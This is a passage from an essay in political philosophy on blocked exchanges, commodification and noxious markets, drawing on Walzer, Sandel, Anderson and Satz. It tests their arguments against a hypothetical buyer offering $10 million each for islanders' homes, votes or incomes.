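At $10 million each, a buyer with $1 billion can buy out 100 islanders, and a buyer with $100 billion can buy out all 10,000. Suppose the islanders are all delighted with the price. Wealth is now more evenly spread, because the buyer has $100 billion less and each islander has $10 million more. But the buyer has also used money to acquire a homeland, which money could not buy before. In Walzer's terms, the sale has reduced the buyer's monopoly of money and increased the dominance of money.

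Raising the price does not help with dominance. It makes the islanders better off, but it also makes them more likely to sell the island. A defender of buyouts can check whether both sides gain from each transaction, but Walzer would be concerned with what the buyer can do after making thousands of them.

One of Walzer's examples of the danger is George Pullman, who made railway carriages. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recounts in his April 1983 review of the book for The New York Review of Books that Pullman built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned the factory's machines. As both their employer and their landlord, he had a kind of power that citizens normally give only to a government they can vote out. A buyer who acquired most of an island and employed the people who stayed would be in a similar position, even if everyone who left had been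 very well paid.

Arneson doubts that the dominance of a good has much to do with the domination of people. He defines domination as having a great deal of control over another person's life, without being subject to similar control in return, and using it in ways that person has good reason to find degrading or onerous. A buyer who pays the islanders and never deals with them again does not dominate them. Walzer's argument is therefore strong when the buyer acquires votes, courts or a company town, but weaker when the sellers move away with their money. In that case, the objector needs to show that losing a homeland is bad for some other reason.

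Blocking exchanges may also do too little to limit the power of wealth. Dworkin points out that wealth influences politics mainly by buying television time, and only rarely by buying votes. A very rich buyer could obey all fourteen blocks and still own newspapers, pay for campaigns and hire retired officials. Walzer knows that money can cross boundaries indirectly, and he supports taxation and strong trade unions as well as blocked exchanges. But this makes it harder to believe that large fortunes are harmless once the right exchanges are blocked. If a buyer became as rich as a super-beneficiary might, a society that wanted to keep money in its sphere would probably have to limit the buyer's fortune too.

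### Do people agree about what goods mean?

Walzer's blocked exchanges depend on shared meanings, and Dworkin's main objection is that Americans do not share the meanings Walzer attributes to them. Walzer thought American society was already committed to providing medical care by need, because it paid for much of that care from public funds. But Americans also let rich people buy much better care than poor people receive. Dworkin saw no reason to treat the public spending as evidence of what medicine really means to Americans and the private spending as a lapse. One could equally say that medicine belongs to the market with a few exceptions, or that a public minimum with private extras is exactly what justice requires.

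Dworkin suspected Walzer of relying on a hidden assumption that the spheres are fixed in advance, so that a society which provides some medical care by need must provide all of it that way. He also thought agreement would not be enough to make a society's arrangements just. Walzer had accepted that a caste system could be just in a society whose traditions supported it. Philosophers call this kind of view conventionalism, because it makes justice depend on a society's conventions. Dworkin insisted that justice should be "our critic not our mirror". Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly complained that Walzer's relativism left readers with no reason to prefer his vision of a just society to anyone else's.

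In a letter to The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer denied that the spheres were fixed. He wrote that people discover them by studying a particular society, and that their boundaries can change. He distinguished disagreements within a tradition from disagreements between radically different traditions. The American argument about affirmative action is of the first kind, since both sides accept that jobs should have something to do with talent. A critic can tell them that they are failing to live up to their own principles, much as Dworkin's ideal judge finds the principles underlying a body of law. Where traditions differ radically, Walzer argued, politics may have to take the place of justice, and people should negotiate a settlement rather than impose one.

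Dworkin replied that his judge chooses between rival interpretations partly by asking which comes closer to abstract justice. If Walzer does the same, he concedes that justice does not depend on convention. If he doesn't, he needs another way to tell which interpretation is better, and his letter doesn't offer one.

Reiner says Walzer never claimed that Americans agree on how to distribute health care, only that they agree on the value of a long and healthy life. Walzer infers from this that care should go to those who need it. Anyone who disagrees must show that Americans do not care so much about longevity, or that selling medical care is compatible with caring about it. The second seems easy to show. People need food to live long lives, yet most countries let shops sell it and help those who cannot afford it, so agreement about the purpose of a good may not settle how it should be distributed.

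In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstands money and is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for it. He gives a different explanation of why some monetary transactions are wrong, and thinks people should question the meanings of goods instead of treating them as settled. Classifying goods by their relation to money can also be hard. A public hospital, for example, treats patients by need, but it pays its nurses and has to decide whether a scanner is worth more than another ward.

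The social meanings of goods also change. British army officers bought their commissions until 1871, which would now seem outrageous. Meanings could also shift in favour of selling, and if enough islanders came to regard their homes as investments, Walzer would have no further reason to block the sale. A rich buyer could encourage this shift by making generous offers every year until refusing one seemed odd. Eventually, nearly all goods might be for sale with general approval.

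Walzer could object that the buyer had distorted the island's culture, as he says wealthy elites have often done. The objection is fair, but it requires a way to tell a distorted change of mind from an honest one. If most islanders now prefer the money, what the island currently means to them cannot show that they came to that view in the wrong way. Walzer would have to appeal to something else, such as a right to form one's views free of another person's economic power. People could defend that right in societies with very different ideas about land, and it would justify much of what Walzer used social meanings to justify.

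### New members with other meanings

Reiner describes migration and cultural diversity as a "stark test case" for Walzer, because newcomers may not share the meanings his theory relies on. Digital minds would be a more extreme test, because until people accepted them as members, the prevailing meaning would be that of software, which companies buy and sell. Walzer says people treat animals as marketable because they think of them as lacking personality, and a society could think the same of a conscious program. If it were wrong, selling such a mind would be an injustice that the society's shared understandings concealed. Dworkin's complaint about caste applies again here and seems decisive, because a being's worth cannot depend entirely on what others have agreed to think of it.

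Walzer's view of membership would make it difficult to defend excluding digital minds. He argued that a democracy that brings in guest workers must offer them citizenship, because otherwise citizens rule over people who live under the same laws but have no say in them. If digital minds worked in an economy and had to obey its laws, similar reasoning would favour admitting them. Their understandings of land, income and votes would then count as well.

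Minds that had learned from human books could inherit human ideas about homes and citizenship, and would then argue with us within a shared tradition. But a mind that can run on any suitable hardware may have no use for the idea of a homeland. If most members were such minds, and a good's meaning were simply what most members thought it was, they could vote to make the island an ordinary asset.

Walzer says that when people in a divided society have radically different traditions, they should negotiate. This gives the islanders some protection, since they could insist that their land stay off the market while digital minds traded data centres freely among themselves. But negotiators can also make concessions, and the digital majority might ask the islanders to name a price.

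## Sandel and Anderson on goods that are degraded by sale

Walzer's objection to a sale depends on what a community takes a good to mean, so it weakens if the community changes its mind. The philosophers Michael Sandel and Elizabeth Anderson think a whole community can be wrong about how to value something. In their view, selling certain goods degrades them, even when the seller is willing and the price is high.

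People sometimes object to the sale itself, even in ordinary business deals. In 1995 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police sold Disney the right to market the Mounties' image worldwide, for $2.5 million a year and a share of the fees from T-shirts, teddy bears and maple syrup. An editorial writer at Toronto's *Globe and Mail* did not object to the price but resented that the police had sold the image at all. Sandel (1998) tells this story in *What Money Can't Buy*, a pair of lectures he gave at Oxford, and tries to explain what such a critic could mean.

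### Coercion and corruption

Sandel separates two objections that people often treat as one. The argument from coercion is about consent. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has agreed to the sale, but poverty left him little choice, so Sandel doubts that he agreed freely. The argument from corruption is about the good being sold. If selling body parts degrades the human body, a millionaire who sells a kidney on a whim also does something wrong.

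If the peasant had a decent income and other ways to earn money, the argument from coercion would no longer apply, because it is not an objection to selling kidneys as such. The argument from corruption would still apply in full, and Sandel considers it the more fundamental of the two. He criticises liberals who think fair background conditions would fix everything wrong with commodification.

A very rich buyer could create those conditions itself by giving every islander a comfortable, unconditional income for life, then making its $10 million offer a year later. Nobody would then be selling out of need, and a critic who still objected would have to rely on the corruption objection or on harm to someone other than the seller.

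In his 2012 book, also called *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel renames the argument from coercion "the fairness argument". In a Boston Review essay drawn from the book, he applies both the fairness and corruption arguments to universities that quietly admit the children of rich donors. He argues that the practice is unfair to applicants with poorer parents and that it corrupts an institution that exists to pursue truth and reward scholarship. Sandel still says the fairness argument rests on the ideal of consent, but the rejected applicants have no part in the bargain, so their complaint cannot be that they consented under pressure. The fairness argument therefore covers more than the argument from coercion did, including complaints from people outside the bargain, which the argument for buyouts leaves out.

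Sandel also compares things money cannot buy with things it can buy but perhaps should not. A hired friend is not a friend, whereas a bought kidney works as well as a donated one. He places a wedding toast that a best man orders from a website for $149 between these two cases. The toast may move the couple to tears, but they would probably think less of it if they knew where it came from. He suggests that selling a kidney may likewise degrade the good without destroying it.

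The comparison is weaker than it looks. A toast matters largely because a friend wrote it, so buying one removes much of its value. A kidney's value to the patient does not depend on the donor's motives, so Sandel needs another account of what its sale degrades. He accepts that the corruption argument must be made separately for each good. Wells (2014), in *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy*, notes that most of the 2012 book consists of examples, largely from newspapers. Even if all of them are convincing, they do not show whether selling an island would degrade it.

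### Paying for a pregnancy

Sandel and Anderson both apply the argument to commercial surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for other people and gives it up for a fee. In the typical American contract of the time, the woman conceived by artificial insemination with the husband's sperm and received $10,000 plus medical expenses. The broker took another $15,000. The industry has since grown, reaching about $14 billion worldwide in 2022, according to Danielowski's *Reproduction as Work* (2023).

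Mary Beth Whitehead signed a surrogacy contract with William and Elizabeth Stern, then fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court in New Jersey upheld the contract, reasoning that Mr Stern had paid for a service and could not have bought his own child. The state's Supreme Court struck the contract down in 1988, calling it the sale of a child, or at least of a mother's right to her child. It gave Mr Stern custody and Whitehead visiting rights. Baughman's *In Search of Common Ground* quotes the court's view that there are "values that society deems more important than granting to wealth whatever it can buy".

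Sandel agrees with the Supreme Court that the contract was for more than a service. It required Whitehead to renounce her parental rights, and it let the Sterns refuse a baby born with an abnormality, although they would still have had to support the child financially.

One complaint about the contract is that Whitehead could not have given informed consent. She already had children, but she had never borne a child and given it up for money, so she could not have known what that would be like. Brokers could meet this complaint by hiring only women who had been surrogates before. That would not answer Sandel's other complaint that the contract treats a child as a source of profit and a woman's body as a factory, and pays her not to bond with the child.

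Sandel takes part of this argument from Anderson's 1990 article *Is Women's Labor a Commodity?* She argues that pregnancy, as a social practice, rightly promotes an emotional bond between mother and child, and that the surrogacy contract requires the surrogate to repress whatever love she feels. Anderson calls this "alienated labor", meaning work that the worker must divert from its proper purpose. "Alienated" here does not refer to transferring an entitlement. KevinMD's *Contract pregnancy ethics and moral issues* (2010) explains that, for Anderson, the contract reduces the pregnant woman to an "environment" for the fetus, although she is in a developing relationship with a child.

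Sandel even thinks surrogacy can be worse than selling babies. Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia, secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Pregnant girls came to him for abortions, which were then illegal, and he persuaded some of them to give birth instead. Hicks found homes for children already conceived, while a surrogacy broker recruits women to become pregnant for money. Sandel thinks surrogacy is worse because it is deliberate and voluntary, features a defender would cite in its favour.

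Liberal feminists reply that a state which refuses to recognise surrogacy contracts fails to take women seriously as independent agents. In *Issues in Political Theory*, McKinnon discusses this reply alongside Anderson's claim that surrogates are often "self-effacing" and hope that a pregnancy will cure their feelings of inadequacy. If true, this casts doubt on their consent, but it is a claim about individual psychology and could easily be false of many surrogates. Phillips (2017) reports that ethnographers who study surrogacy object to such moralising. The philosopher Vida Panitch associates the moralising mainly with critics of commodification, and thinks critics of exploitation can avoid it.

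Unpaid surrogacy presents a further difficulty. *Surrogacy: For Love But Not for Money?* compares two cases and argues that people construct the difference between commercial and altruistic surrogacy, because they expect both kinds of surrogate to act from selflessness and care. A woman who carries a baby for her sister also has to part with it and may hold back her feelings. If holding them back is what makes surrogacy wrong, then carrying a baby for a sister is wrong too, and few people think so.

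Perhaps the difference is that the sister can change her mind, whereas the Sterns went to court. Sandel later suggested a remedy that fits this explanation. In his reply to critics in Boston Review's *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, he says that someone who disapproves of commercial surrogacy might leave it legal but tell courts not to enforce the contracts. People could still pay surrogates, but could not use the law to make a surrogate hand over a child she had come to love.

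### How to value something, and how much

In the chapter *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor*, Debra Satz uses the term "asymmetry thesis" for the view that paying for pregnancy is worse than paying for other work. The thesis needs a defence because nurses and undertakers are also paid to hide their feelings. Anderson defends it as part of a general theory of value, which she set out in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson 1990) and developed in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson 1993).

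Anderson thinks we need to ask *how* to value goods as well as how much they are worth, because valuing takes different forms and doesn't vary only in strength. One form is use. Someone who values a van this way treats it as a means to their own ends and would swap it for any other van that did the job. Other things call for respect, appreciation or love. Respecting a person means taking account of her wishes even when they are inconvenient. A visitor who appreciates a painting attends to its own qualities, and a father who loves his daughter would not exchange her for a cleverer child.

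These attitudes depend on shared customs. Nobody can honour a teacher in a society that has no recognised ways of showing honour. A change in customs can therefore deprive people of a way of valuing things, even if their private feelings stay the same.

Markets are suitable for goods that people properly value for their use. According to a teaching handout, Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, Anderson identifies five norms that govern such goods. They fit a van well and a public park badly:

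| Market norm | Buying a van | Sharing a public park |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Buyer and seller need no other relationship | People meet as fellow citizens |
| Self-interested | Each side looks after its own advantage | Citizens maintain the park for everyone |
| Exclusive | The owner can keep other people out | Anyone may enter without paying |
| Want-regarding | The dealer does not ask why the buyer wants it | Citizens owe one another reasons for changing it |
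| Reliant on exit | An unhappy customer goes to another dealer | An unhappy citizen complains, campaigns or votes |

The last row uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and arguing for change). Anderson regards parks, roads and schools as political goods, which citizens share and should govern by voice. Schools especially need voice because they train future citizens.

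Market norms can also spoil goods that no government provides. A doctor who works for a for-profit company may feel pressure to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay and to give worse care to those who cannot. A couple who divide the housework by contract may start to see their marriage as a set of separate benefits and lose some of its intimacy.

A class whose notes Pomona College published accepted Anderson's description of market norms but doubted some of her conclusions. The notes express a preference for watching people in a clean, safe shopping mall over a dirty, dangerous public park, and observe that local control of schools often comes with unequal funding. As the notes suggest, having a voice does not guarantee citizens a good park or school, so the case for public ownership partly depends on how well it works.

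### Citizenship as a reason to limit markets

Sandel takes a related ideal of politics from the republican tradition of Aristotle and Rousseau. On this view, being free means sharing in self-government as well as having one's rights respected. Citizens therefore need virtues such as a sense of obligation to one another and an ability to deliberate about the common good. Modest republicans value these virtues because free institutions would collapse without them, while those Sandel calls robust republicans think taking part in politics is itself an essential part of a good life.

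Sandel's main example is the army. Someone who cared only about choice would rank the volunteer army first, the Civil War system of substitutes and exemption fees second, and plain conscription last. The coercion argument casts doubt on this ranking where poor people enlist because they have few alternatives. African Americans made up 30% of the US army troops sent to the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, while children of the richest 15% enlisted at one-fifth of the national rate. A more equal society could meet this objection and still keep a volunteer army.

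It could not answer the republican objection that citizens corrupt a duty they owe one another when they turn it into a job. Rousseau wrote that people in a truly free country would pay for the privilege of performing their duties. Sandel asks why, if soldiering is just another job, the army should not hire foreigners or contract the fighting out to a company. He concludes that the Civil War exemption, the volunteer army and hired mercenaries all violate republican citizenship.

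If Sandel's ideal implies that a well-paid volunteer army is wrong even in an equal society, many readers may doubt the ideal rather than the army. A modest republican can reply only with evidence that paying soldiers makes other citizens less public-spirited. A robust republican does not need that evidence, but has to persuade people who would rather devote their lives to music or family that politics is essential to living well.

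Sandel applies the same ideal to votes and to inequality. He fears that rich and poor will stop meeting as they move into separate schools, neighbourhoods and even playgrounds. In the 1990s, parents could pay $4.95 an hour for a padded indoor playground. A buyer of islands or income guarantees could separate people in a similar way, without degrading anything it bought, if those it enriched stopped using the services they had shared with their neighbours.

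### Why the lack of a common measure is not enough

According to Sandel, anyone who argues from corruption denies that a single unit of value can measure all goods without loss. Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. Qizilbash (2019) notes that Sandel partly blames the spread of market reasoning on the utilitarian assumptions behind much economic advice, including advice from economists who know the limits of utilitarianism.

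Sandel doubts that anyone can prove or refute commensurability in general, so he tells a story about Oxford in the 1970s. When St Anne's, then a women's college, considered relaxing its ban on overnight male guests, older faculty members had moral objections but were embarrassed to state them, so they complained about the cost of hot water and worn mattresses instead. The college agreed to allow each student three guests a week if each guest paid 50 pence a night, and the next day's *Guardian* carried the headline "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night". The fee may well have covered the hot water, but it did not answer the moral objection.

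Goods can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measure, and still be comparable. Two goods are incomparable only if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. No unit measures both a child's life and a day at the beach, but people can easily say which matters more. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, which makes it easy to think that goods without a common measure can never be ranked.

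Slightly improving one of two options can help to reveal that they are incomparable. Suppose an islander cannot choose between staying and taking $10 million to leave. If the two options were exactly equal, another $1,000 should make her prefer to leave. If it doesn't, they were not equal, and unless she is unsure what she prefers, they may be incomparable.

This matters for the second premise of the argument for buyouts, that the claimant can pay enough to leave the holder no worse off. Someone who exchanges her home for a sum that can't be compared with it is not worse off, but she is not equally well off either, so it would be strange to call her fully compensated. Incommensurability alone does not cause this problem, because the smallest acceptable payment, *w*, depends on which outcome is better for her, and she can often judge that without a common unit.

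Nor does incommensurability make a trade wrong. A violinist may sell an instrument she loves to pay for her son's education, and people who take jobs abroad give up years near their parents. They can regret what they lose without having done anything wrong. To show that a sale is wrong, an objector needs to connect the kind of value a good has with the act of selling it:

1. The good calls for respect, love or some other attitude higher than use.
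2. Selling it treats it merely as something to use.
3. It is wrong to treat such a good in that way.

Most of the problems are in the second step. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz points out that a religious person can sell a Bible without thinking that its price expresses its worth, and that a paid carer can love the children she looks after. People can also regard food as a basic human need without objecting to the sale of spaghetti.

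An objector might answer that taking money expresses a low valuation whatever the seller privately feels. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) reads Anderson partly this way, as saying that we need separate spheres to express different kinds of valuation. Critics reply that what money expresses is only a convention. The objector could instead point to the terms of a contract, which may force the seller to act against the proper attitude, as Whitehead's did. A widespread practice of selling might also make it harder for everyone else to value a good properly. These two arguments do not rely on symbolism, but they require evidence about the particular contract or practice.

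### An offer made with respect

Suppose the island's buyer is as considerate as possible. Its representatives spend two years there, learn the language and ask the islanders' assembly for permission before approaching anyone. They offer $10 million per person, promise to look after the graves and let families return every summer. They make clear that they will accept a refusal. The islanders who agree feel grief and gratitude.

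This is hardly a market transaction by Anderson's norms. The buyer knows the islanders personally, listens to their reasons, answers to their assembly and does not shut them out afterwards. It still pursues its own interests, but people do that in many agreements that nobody finds degrading. Someone who objects to markets only because they are cold would therefore have little to object to here.

But good intentions do not always prevent offence. Sandel begins his lectures with the historian Christopher Hill, who as a young Oxford tutor received a £5 tip from a student at the end of term. The student may have meant it as thanks, but Sandel assumes Hill saw it as an indignity. Adam Smith, by contrast, thought universities should pay teachers according to how many students they attracted. Some islanders might feel about the $10 million as Hill did about the tip. That would give them a good reason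 to refuse it, but not to stop an unoffended neighbour from accepting it.

Surrogacy suggests a more exact test. Even if a couple treated a surrogate with great kindness and paid her $10 million, an enforceable contract would still oblige her to give up a child she had come to love, and their kindness could not correct what was wrong with her promise. A similar clause in a contract with islanders might forbid them to teach their children the island's songs or to call the island home. Without such a clause, they would have to leave but could go on loving the place, as many emigrants do.

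A parent who sells a child wrongs the child, even if the money pays for the other children's education. An island has no comparable claim to its inhabitants' care, though an objector might insist that loving a homeland, like loving a child, means refusing to sell it. The other islanders might have such a claim. If 9,000 of the 10,000 accept, the rest may keep their houses but lose the school, the ferry and most of their friends. Paying a set amount per person, however politely, treats something they hold together as 10,000 separate possessions.

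The argument from corruption is much weaker against selling a guaranteed income, because people already value money mainly for its use. An objector could say that the guarantee expresses citizens' concern for one another, but a person who sells hers does not take away anyone else's. On Sandel's republican view, by contrast, selling a vote would be wrong however courteous the buyer was.

### How to decide what attitude a good deserves

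This argument assumes that we can tell which attitude suits which good. Sandel warns that taking the proper attitude from our own society's customs leads to conventionalism, which leaves us unable to object when the customs change and more things come up for sale. Deriving it from the essential nature of motherhood or citizenship, he says, leads to essentialism, the idea that nature has fixed the purposes of social practices.

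Critics can bring either charge against Anderson. Her claim about the proper end of pregnancy sounds essentialist, especially to women who do not experience pregnancy as she describes it. In *Parenthood, Altruism, and the Market*, Mora similarly objects that commercial surrogacy itself relies on the story that women are naturally disposed to sacrifice themselves. On the other charge, the 1995 *Hypatia* review *Value in Ethics and Economics* argues that Anderson's account of rationality, which depends on social dialogue, cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

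Sandel replies that we can start from our moral intuitions without treating them as final. Defenders of surrogacy often say that if men may sell sperm, women should be free to sell their reproductive capacity too. Sandel thinks that reflecting on surrogacy should instead make us doubt whether it was harmless for a sperm bank to offer Harvard students $35 per specimen, up to three times a week. We can also start from an ideal, such as republican citizenship, work out what it implies about both disputed and accepted practices, and revise either the ideal or our judgments.

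This method answers both charges as Sandel states them, since it treats neither custom nor nature as decisive. But it doesn't determine which intuition to give up. Someone who is sure that selling sperm is harmless could use the same comparison to conclude that surrogacy is harmless too. The method works better when a comparison reveals a difference that both sides can recognise, such as that between finding a home for an unwanted baby and paying a woman to conceive one.

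### Should the state take sides?

Even if Sandel is right about what a good deserves, liberals may deny that the state should enforce his view. *What Money Can't Buy*, the London Review of Books' review of his 2012 book, describes a common defence of markets, which is that people disagree about what is valuable and nobody has the authority to decide for everyone else. Satz adds that buying a wedding toast may be tasteless, but a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude". The Pomona class similarly worried that preventing degradation easily turns into snobbery.

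Sandel first answers that a sale can be wrong without warranting a criminal ban, since a ban can do more harm than the practice. He also notes that people disagree about fairness as much as about the meaning of parenthood, so disagreement is no reason to prefer arguments from fairness. His deeper reply is to reject John Rawls's idea that a liberal state must be neutral about the good. Ignatieff, in *The Price of Everything*, calls him that idea's most prominent critic. Sandel believes that keeping ideas of the good life out of politics has left citizens unable to discuss where markets belong.

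He is right that disagreement alone cannot decide the matter, but liberals have another reason for treating the two arguments differently. A law against unfair bargains protects somebody from unfair treatment, whereas a law against a corrupting sale may protect neither buyer nor seller, and it implies that both value their own possessions wrongly.

Sandel argues against this view with two examples. In the first, a wealthy collector wants to buy a human kidney to display on his mantelpiece. In the second, he wants both kidneys from a peasant who is willing to die to pay for his children's education. Nearly everyone would stop the second sale, but they could be objecting to the peasant's poverty or his death, so the example does not show that people would ban a sale for its corrupting effect alone.

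Anderson (1993) has an answer that liberals may find easier to accept. Her chapter *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* defends stricter limits on markets in the name of freedom and autonomy. She understands freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different valuations, and autonomy as confident self-government. If selling a good in one way prevents other people from valuing it in another, a ban could leave them freer overall. The Pomona class tried this argument on prostitution and found that tolerating it would at most make some people freer and others less free. They also thought her claims about its effects on attitudes to women needed evidence.

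The effects are easier to see for the island. If one family leaves, everyone else can go on living as islanders, but selling the whole island takes that option away from those who would have refused and from children too young to choose. A ban would cost each willing seller $10 million, which is also a serious loss of options. A liberal might therefore let families sell one at a time but forbid any purchase that would end the community. Since a patient buyer could empty the island house by house, the law would also need to limit how many homes one buyer could buy.

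## Satz on markets that destroy equal standing

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Debra Satz (2010) argues that some markets, which she calls noxious, leave people unable to deal with one another as equals. This argument avoids the charge, which Jollimore expects from libertarians, of imposing one view of a good's value on everybody.

### Results and sources

In the chapter *Noxious Markets*, Satz assesses markets on four parameters. Two concern a market's results, and two concern its sources, meaning the condition people are in when they come to trade.

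One bad result is extreme harm to individuals. Satz starts with destitution, but she also counts harm to what the economist Amartya Sen calls agency interests, people's interests in helping to decide matters that affect them. A benign dictator could keep everyone well fed and still leave those interests unmet.

The other is extreme harm to society, by which Satz mainly means harm to equal standing. People have equal standing when they can make claims on one another without having to beg or push anyone around. Child labour can damage it even when it feeds a family, because children who work instead of going to school may never learn to claim their rights as adults.

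When Satz examines a market's sources, she looks for weak agency. Agency is weak when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, or when somebody else makes the deal for them, as parents do when they send a child to work. In one study of people in India who had sold a kidney, 79% regretted it and would not recommend it to others, which suggests that many had not known how the sale would affect them.

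Satz also looks for vulnerability. A destitute seller, or a buyer who urgently needs something only a few suppliers have, may accept almost any terms.

A high score on a single parameter can make a market noxious. Satz gives no formula for combining the scores and expects people to disagree about where to draw the line. One of her examples is the sale of diamonds to pay for civil wars. This trade does extreme harm, and agency is weak because the wars' victims have no part in the sales.

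Satz applies the parameters to whole practices, because a sale that helps one family can do damage once it becomes common. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found that in parts of India where many people sold kidneys, creditors put more pressure on debtors. Satz infers that a poor person who wants to keep both kidneys may find it harder to borrow there, since lenders prefer customers with more collateral. Similarly, if people could sell their guaranteed incomes for $10 million, welfare officials might question whether anyone who hadn't sold theirs needed help with the rent.

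### Citizenship in place of meanings

Satz agrees with Walzer, Sandel and Anderson that markets in different goods need different rules, but she does not think the rules should depend on what the goods mean. Like Dworkin, she doubts that people agree about these meanings, and she thinks that even if they did, their agreement would rarely settle how to distribute a good.

Her main illustration is a memo from Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which leaked to *The Economist* in 1992. Summers suggested encouraging dirty industries to move to poor countries. He measured the cost of pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death, so the cost was lowest where wages were lowest. Satz points out that people could object to the memo without sharing a view of nature, and that someone could accept pollution permit trading among American companies and still condemn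 the memo. She attributes the widespread outrage to poor countries' weak bargaining position, the possibility that their governments would ignore the people living near the dumps, and the danger to those people's health.

Satz draws her own limits on markets from an account of citizenship by the British sociologist T. H. Marshall. He thought full members of a society need political rights, such as the right to take part in making its laws, and civil rights, such as the right to own property. They also need social rights, which guarantee a minimum level of economic welfare and a share in the society's life by its prevailing standards. Citizens have all these rights whatever their wealth, family or merit.

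The three kinds of rights depend on one another. An equal right to vote is little use to someone who cannot read the ballot, so Satz concludes that a democracy must guarantee everyone some level of schooling, health care and physical security. It can do this without banning private supply, since she does not think selling lessons or medicine corrupts them.

Equal citizenship is also disputed, and Satz admits that philosophers disagree about what it means to interact as equals. But a state that gives every adult one vote has already committed to some version of equal citizenship, while it has not committed to a view of the proper way to love an island. Satz's argument is therefore easier to use in a society whose members value things differently.

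### Why money is not enough

Many people who care about inequality would rather redistribute income and then leave markets alone. The economist James Tobin called them general egalitarians. Thomas Schelling, another economist, illustrated their reasoning with a fuel shortage in which the government gives every family a petrol coupon and bans its sale. A poor family without a car would rather have food, and a rich driver would buy the coupon, so the ban leaves both worse off. The argument for buyouts applies the same reasoning to incomes, votes and homelands.

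Satz replies that people can owe someone a particular good without owing her its cash value. She borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon about a starving woman who would happily go without a decent diet to build a monument to her god. Someone with a duty to feed her has no duty to pay for the monument, however much more it matters to her, because the duty comes from her need for food.

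A guaranteed income probably rests on a similar duty to keep people out of destitution. But when an outside buyer offers $10 million for that income, nobody is asking the other citizens to pay for a monument. Scanlon's monument example shows what they may decline to fund, but showing that they may stop the sale requires a further argument.

Education is Satz's best case. Suppose a woman who never went to school receives a large sum of money as an adult and now prefers the money to the schooling. By her own preferences she is fully compensated, as the second premise of the argument for buyouts requires. But the money has not enabled her to weigh evidence on a jury or take a meaningful part in politics. Satz concludes that the conditions of equal citizenship "cannot be cashed out" in money or welfare. For the same reason, a wheelchair user who cannot get into a polling station needs a ramp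 more than money.

This works best for abilities that people acquire slowly, mostly in childhood, and for access that only a public body can arrange. It works much less well for a guaranteed income, because money can replace most of what the income provides.

Satz also describes Baldev, an Indian ploughman who had bonded his labour to a landlord to repay a debt. Money his wife received from a relative paid off the debt and freed him, but two years later he asked the landlord to take him back. Satz sees this as servility, because Baldev had spent his life letting others decide for him and placed little value on deciding for himself. If she is right, a windfall could not give him equal standing. But Baldev said he had worried about a child falling ill or a crop failing, and a secure income would have relieved both worries. His story may show that a single payment is a poor substitute for security,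 which is a good reason to be careful about selling a guaranteed income.

### The lifeboat that nobody may sell

Satz's discussion of the *Titanic* provides the further argument that Scanlon's example lacks. Schelling wrote that the ship had enough lifeboats for first class and that everyone expected the steerage passengers to drown. His account is historically doubtful, but Satz uses it to ask what is wrong with selling safety by class of ticket.

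Part of the answer is that passengers had weak agency, because they believed the ship was unsinkable, and that the harm was extreme. Many steerage passengers also could not have afforded a better ticket. Satz therefore changes the example so that everyone knows the risk and can easily afford first class, but some still choose a cheaper ticket without a place in a lifeboat. She doubts that protecting passengers from their own choices is a strong enough reason to forbid the cheap ticket, since societies let people climb mountains and skydive.

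Satz objects to what selling tickets without lifeboat seats would do to relations between people. If the ship sinks, the passengers in the boats must decide whether to push away those in the water, sell them seats or take them aboard in return for a promise of servitude. Even if the ship never sinks, employers could make their staff travel on the cheapest tickets, so that a choice for some people becomes a condition of employment for others. Satz concludes that equal citizens must have some rights that they cannot contract away.

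A guaranteed minimum is enough in this case: every passenger must have a place in a lifeboat, but some may have better cabins. Schelling thought the trouble was inequality on a single ship, and he would have let poor people sail on a cheaper ship with no lifeboats. Satz finds it puzzling that equal citizenship should require equal safety. Equal citizenship may require more equality in education and political influence, where a large gap can make some people seem to matter less than others.

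Satz's argument is partly about people with and without access to lifeboats sharing a ship. If nobody aboard has a lifeboat, nobody has to push anyone else out of one. The remaining danger is that employers could require staff to use such ships, and a law against this might deal with it.

A guaranteed income is like a place in a lifeboat on a shared ship. If someone sells her income and later becomes destitute, her neighbours must let her go hungry, pay for her support a second time, or help her on terms they choose. The ban on selling protects them from having to make that choice and her from having to beg.

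### Scoring the three offers

We can apply the parameters to the three offers of $10 million by imagining two sellers. The poor seller left school at 12, owes money to several lenders and has no independent adviser. The rich seller already has $20 million, employs a good lawyer and takes a year to decide. Since Satz's parameters have no exact scale, the scores are rough judgments about what would happen if such sales became common:

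| Offer and seller | Harm to the seller | Harm to equal standing | Weak agency | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, poor seller** | High | High | High | High |
| **Income, rich seller** | Low | Some | Low | Low |
| **Vote, poor seller** | Some | High | High | High |
| **Vote, rich seller** | Some | High | Low | Low |
| **Homeland, poor seller** | High | Depends on new citizenship | High | High |
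| **Homeland, rich seller** | Low | Depends on new citizenship | High | Low |

The poor seller scores high on vulnerability even though $10 million is a generous price that financially comfortable people would accept too. She would have taken $500, and she is in no position to refuse a bad clause in the contract. Her risk of extreme harm comes mostly from lenders or swindlers who may later take the money. If she has sold only her vote, she still has her guaranteed income to live on.

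The rich seller is not vulnerable in any of the three cases. Her agency is also stronger, but still incomplete because the sales are permanent. Satz opposes lifelong labour contracts even at fair pay, partly because people do not know what they will want decades later. A lawyer who explains the contract to a client of 30 still cannot tell her what she will care about at 70.

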